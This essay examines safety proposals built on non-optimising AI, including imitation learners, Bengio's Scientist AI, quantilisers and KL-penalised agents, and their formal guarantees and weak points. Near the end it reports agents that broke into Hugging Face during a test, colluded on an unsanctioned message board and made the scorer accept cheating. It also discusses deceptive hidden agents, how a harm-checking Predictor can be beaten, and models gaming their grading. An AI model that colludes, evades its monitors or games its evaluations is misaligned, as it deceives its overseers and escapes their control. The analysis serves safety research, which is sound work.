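Some researchers hope to get useful work from AI systems that make little or no use of a learned score to select outputs. They propose systems that imitate people, answer questions, or choose at random among reasonable options. Such systems are appealing partly because they seem to be, at most, weak optimisers or agents.

### From "not an optimiser" to "safe"

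The reasoning behind these proposals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. This model is not an optimiser (or not an agent).
2. The failures people fear most, such as an AI seizing power, come only from optimisers (or agents).
3. Therefore this model will not cause those failures.

The conclusion follows only if "optimiser" has the same meaning in both premises. Premise 1 is easiest to defend using Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search. But that definition makes premise 2 doubtful. Suppose engineers worked out in advance how to break into every common type of computer system, and stored the steps in a table. A program that followed the table would do as much damage as one that searched for the steps itself, even though it would run no search.

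Premise 2 is more plausible if an optimiser is anything that reliably steers the world towards a target despite obstacles, since it is hard to see how an AI could seize and keep power without doing this. But under this definition, finding no search inside a model does not establish premise 1. Developers would have to show that the model does not steer the world in this way within the system where they use it.

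| Meaning of "optimiser" or "agent" | Premise 1, for a model that predicts text | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Many bits compared with random output | False | True, but almost every useful model qualifies |
| Internal search | Uncertain, since networks can learn to search | Doubtful, since a stored table can do the same harm |
| Steers the world despite obstacles | Plausible for the model alone, often false once it has tools | Plausible |
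| Changes its policy if its actions have different effects | True of most models with fixed weights | Doubtful, since a fixed policy can do harm in familiar conditions |

Even a sound version of the argument covers only some kinds of harm. A model that misses a tumour in a scan can lead to a patient's death without being an optimiser in any of these senses.

### Imitating people

An imitation learner learns to predict what a person would do next, and then does it. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitation learner, which should imitate humans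 well, would be unlikely to do this.

This argument does not depend on premise 1. People are agents by almost any definition, so a perfect imitation of a person would behave like an agent too. It would be about as safe as the person it imitates, so it probably wouldn't try to cause human extinction, but it might commit fraud.

When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with that ability. Another commenter replied that few people want so much power. They argued that someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks to get $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share that attitude. The first commenter said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent, but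 still expected imitation learners to be safe, only because they would not be very powerful.

The critic is right that human history is weak evidence about people with superhuman abilities. But an imitator's training data contains no examples of such abilities either, so Cohen and Hutter can reply that a model would have to get those abilities from somewhere else.

### Hidden agents inside an imitator

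Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitation learner could be dangerous. One of them, which Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, is that a model must decide what to think about in order to predict well. The part that makes these decisions would have accuracy as its goal, and might seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. They argue that the simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices have no other effects, so it has no reason to try to influence the outside world.

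In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. To imitate a manager who wants to buy computers, a model might work out which emails and bank transfers would achieve that, but this internal planning does not send the emails or make the transfers. The model then predicts what the manager would do, and managers plan with ordinary human effort and do not take over the world to guarantee a delivery.

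Krueger worried that "achieve this goal" is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a model might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has to fit all its data, and that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that starts treating its own text as a story about a superintelligence and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author would not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author could not write a working plan.

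The strangest of the six came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback. The theories a predictor uses to explain its data might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data to influence whoever uses its predictions. Once the predictor relied on that theory, the beings could insert a harmful "mistake" at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter argue that a theory without the beings will explain the same data more simply. Christiano thought only that this argument might be correct for the systems people will build.

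The last of the six is Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment, in which a hidden agent would imitate people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also argue that such an agent could not protect itself from gradient descent. To imitate well, the network needs a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the hidden agent only approves that part's answer every time, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. Gradient descent should therefore gradually put the agent's parameters to better use.

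Cohen and Hutter say this last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. For example, if the agent and the imitating part share parameters, training is less certain to remove the agent. Their replies also assume that the model learns only by imitation. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods are a serious danger, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible.

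### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio is less confident about imitation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues warn that an AI which only imitates human goals could still become more capable than any human, because many copies can run in parallel and share information quickly. Such an AI could be dangerous if it also had ordinary human moral flaws or an ordinary wish to survive. Cohen is an author of both papers, so they may differ only in emphasis.

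Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest it could help scientists with research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more advanced AI safely. They call the system "safe by design". They expect more computing power to make it safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

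LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, has since worked out the proposal in more detail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central component is a network called the Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is.

The training data for LawZero's Predictor distinguish facts from claims. A program would rewrite most sources as records of who said what, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". This record is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A text in which someone threatens revenge becomes evidence about that person rather than an example to copy. This is LawZero's answer to the worry that a model trained on human text will pick up human drives.

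The dataset stays fixed during training, and nothing that happens after people use a prediction can affect the Predictor's training. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor may learn to forecast the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answers, but training never favours one version of the Predictor over another for the consequences its answers would have.

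A separate program, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the predictions. Before it releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the program withholds the answer and one in 10,000 if it releases it. Releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 4.6, so if the permitted increase is 3, the program withholds it.

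### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm too much even with these checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is defined over Predictors chosen at random before training and sorted into groups with similar loss. It is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

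They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and the Predictor must wrongly approve each one. If a random Predictor makes each error independently with probability 0.1, it makes all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰. But errors can have a common cause. A network that has learned to underestimate the danger of a certain kind of virus might approve all 20 steps because of that one misconception, so the fraction of dangerous Predictors could be nearer to one in ten.

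The theorem assumes a limit on C. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is probably small because training doesn't directly reward harmful consequences, which is plausible but not part of the proof. A network could also contain a hidden optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or have to keep making false predictions, which would raise the loss.

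Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, questions designed to mislead the Predictor, or agents that people build around it. They set out what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

These gaps matter if the Predictor is used to check an agent's plans. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A developer could shut the agent down after a few rejections, but that safeguard would be part of the surrounding system rather than the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls.

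### Quantilisers

Other proposals allow some optimisation but limit its strength. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a base distribution p, such as the plans that human traders might make, and a score for each plan. It ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their total probability under p reaches a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to p. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan that a trader might make.

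The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. The quantiliser's probability of choosing plan x is

Q(x) = p(x)/q for plans in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

(A plan on the boundary may count in part.) So Q(x) is never more than p(x)/q. If c(x) is the cost of plan x, and no cost is negative, then

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x) c(x)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Suppose one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of a trader's plan is then $1 million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes a crash with probability at most one in 10,000, at an expected cost of at most $100 million, whereas a maximiser might cause one every time.

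The guarantee holds even if nobody knows the cost function, which matters because the feared costs are the ones developers have overlooked. The quantiliser also gets the highest average score of any procedure with the same guarantee. If a procedure chose some plan x with a probability above p(x)/q, the guarantee would fail for a cost that falls only on x. Within that limit, a procedure scores best by giving as much probability as possible to the highest-scoring plans, as the quantiliser does.

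In the toy world of ten-bit pictures, the leaky generator produces the overrated string once in 102,000 draws. A quantiliser that uses this generator as its base, with q = 0.01, returns the string once in 1,020 draws and a face the rest of the time.

A quantiliser is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it compares candidates by an explicit score. Its guarantee comes from limiting the selection, so it does not depend on premise 1.

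The guarantee's limit on rare disasters applies equally to rare successes. *Explained simply* describes this as giving up some capability for safety. If one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 finds such a plan at most once in a million attempts.

The factor 1/q also applies to each choice separately. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as under the base distribution. Developers can avoid this by treating the whole sequence as one choice, but then they need a base distribution over complete plans.

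The guarantee also does not help much if a bad plan is fairly common in the base distribution. Suppose one programmer in 500 would tackle a task by writing an AI that pursues it without limits, and that this plan gets a very high score. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose it 20% of the time.

### When the base distribution is a guess

In practice, developers would have to learn the base distribution from data. Training with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model has the same weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person.

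An uncertain predictor has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the person has faced a certain choice 998 times and never done X. A simple Bayesian rule puts the probability of X next time at 1/1,000. An agent that always does X then has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor, although its divergence from the person is infinite. In a new situation with two options, the same rule gives X a probability of 1/2, and the divergence from the predictor is only 0.69 nats. The agent can therefore do something the person never would while diverging little from the predictor, especially in unfamiliar situations.

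A quantiliser built on this predictor would have the same problem. If the predictor gives a disastrous action a probability of 1/1,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could take it 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues recommend a pessimistic imitator as the base. It keeps every still-plausible theory of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two theories remain. Under one, the person does A 90% of the time and B 10%, and under the other, A 80% and B 20%. The imitator gives A 80% and B 10%, and uses the remaining 10% to ask the person for help. If the person is certain to do A under one theory and certain to do B under the other, the imitator always asks. With a suitable setting, a KL penalty towards this imitator is at least as strict as one towards the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* sums up the new principle as "Don't do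 anything I might never do".

An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), proves a related result for an imitator that asks the person it imitates for help. If an event would be unlikely with the person in control throughout, the result limits how likely it can be with the imitator in control. The requests for help also rapidly become less frequent. However, an agent in unfamiliar situations may keep needing supervision, and the exact method takes too much computation to run.

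In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter doubted that new situations are a special problem for imitation, arguing that an agent that can work out what would earn reward in a new situation can probably work out what normal behaviour would be too. This is often true, but reward can be easier to work out than normal behaviour. For example, people would recognise a cure for malaria as a success even if they had no idea what the normal steps towards one would be.

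### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster says 2%. If the forecaster says 99% instead, customers withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%, so either forecast would be accurate.

If developers train a forecaster on how accurate its published forecasts turn out to be, it may learn to publish a 99% chance that the bank will fail rather than a 2% chance. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a correct forecast of 99% has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.098 for a correct forecast of 2%, because the outcome is more certain. Training would then reward the forecaster for causing the bank to fail, even though its developers trained it only for accuracy.

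Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking an AI what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes its incentive to use forecasts to influence events, but the forecasts can be wrong about the actual world. For example, an AI might forecast that a flood will kill a thousand people, as if nobody would read the forecast. The forecast is useful because people will read it and leave, but fewer people will then die than it predicted.

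The 2026 design lets the Predictor account for its own influence but does not train it on the results. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the surrounding program chooses between them using rules that people have written and checked, so someone still decides whether to announce 2% or 99%, but does so openly.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what consequence-invariance rules out. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. A forecaster publishes the probability that the next step is to the right, and any value it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. It could steer the counter to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever the counter is to the right. A consequence-invariant forecaster must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it gives 75% at −3, it must give 25% at +3.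 It therefore cannot steer to +10, which would require 75% at both positions. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The protection depends on symmetries of this kind, and a bank's survival and its failure are not symmetric. Consequence-invariance is also a strict condition for a business to meet. If a company releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one whose forecasts bring in the most customers, it is selecting for consequences, even when it trained every version on fixed data.

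### From predictor to agent

As with a Q-function, turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code, since the program only has to pick the action with the best forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this. They propose keeping any agency in code that people can read and having the Predictor check each action for harm. This helps careful developers but does not stop someone from removing the check. Best-of-n sampling turns an imitator into an optimiser just as easily, and developers can limit how strongly this selects by using a small n or a quantiliser.

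In September 2026, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a language model trained by rewarding results later acts as if it were still seeking reward. Training a language model to imitate human text may also give it goals, such as self-preservation, because the people who wrote the text had goals.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents built on such models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board and taken a strong interest in how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt's summary describes the agents working together over several days to make the scorer accept cheating.

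The networks behind these agents were first trained to predict text, so a safety argument based on that initial training would have been useless by July 2026. The incident fits Cohen and Hutter's view that the danger comes from training for results. But the agents were trained both to imitate people and to get results, and people also cheat in tests, so the incident doesn't show that imitation is harmless.

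In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training from human feedback rewards a high score instead of genuine help, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano expected better grading to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

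### Whether non-optimisers would matter

Soares's answer to proposals of this kind, that non-optimisers can exist but will not matter, is false as a general claim. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not act in the world or pursue a goal there, yet biologists use it widely and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Soares's claim is stronger if "matter" means protecting people from dangerous optimisers that someone else builds. A safe predictor does not stop a competitor from training an agent, and a Scientist AI can block harmful actions only where developers install it. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers will pay for software that completes a task instead of telling them how to do it.

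Non-optimisers could still matter if they made it easier for governments to restrict dangerous systems. Cohen and Hutter propose that regulators limit the spread of agents that plan over long periods, while leaving imitation learners largely alone. People would then keep many of the benefits of AI, which might make the restrictions easier to accept. But today's language models learn first by imitation and then by reward, so regulators could not apply the rule just by checking whether a model learned by imitation. They would also need to know how much reward training the model had received and what kind of system it was running in.
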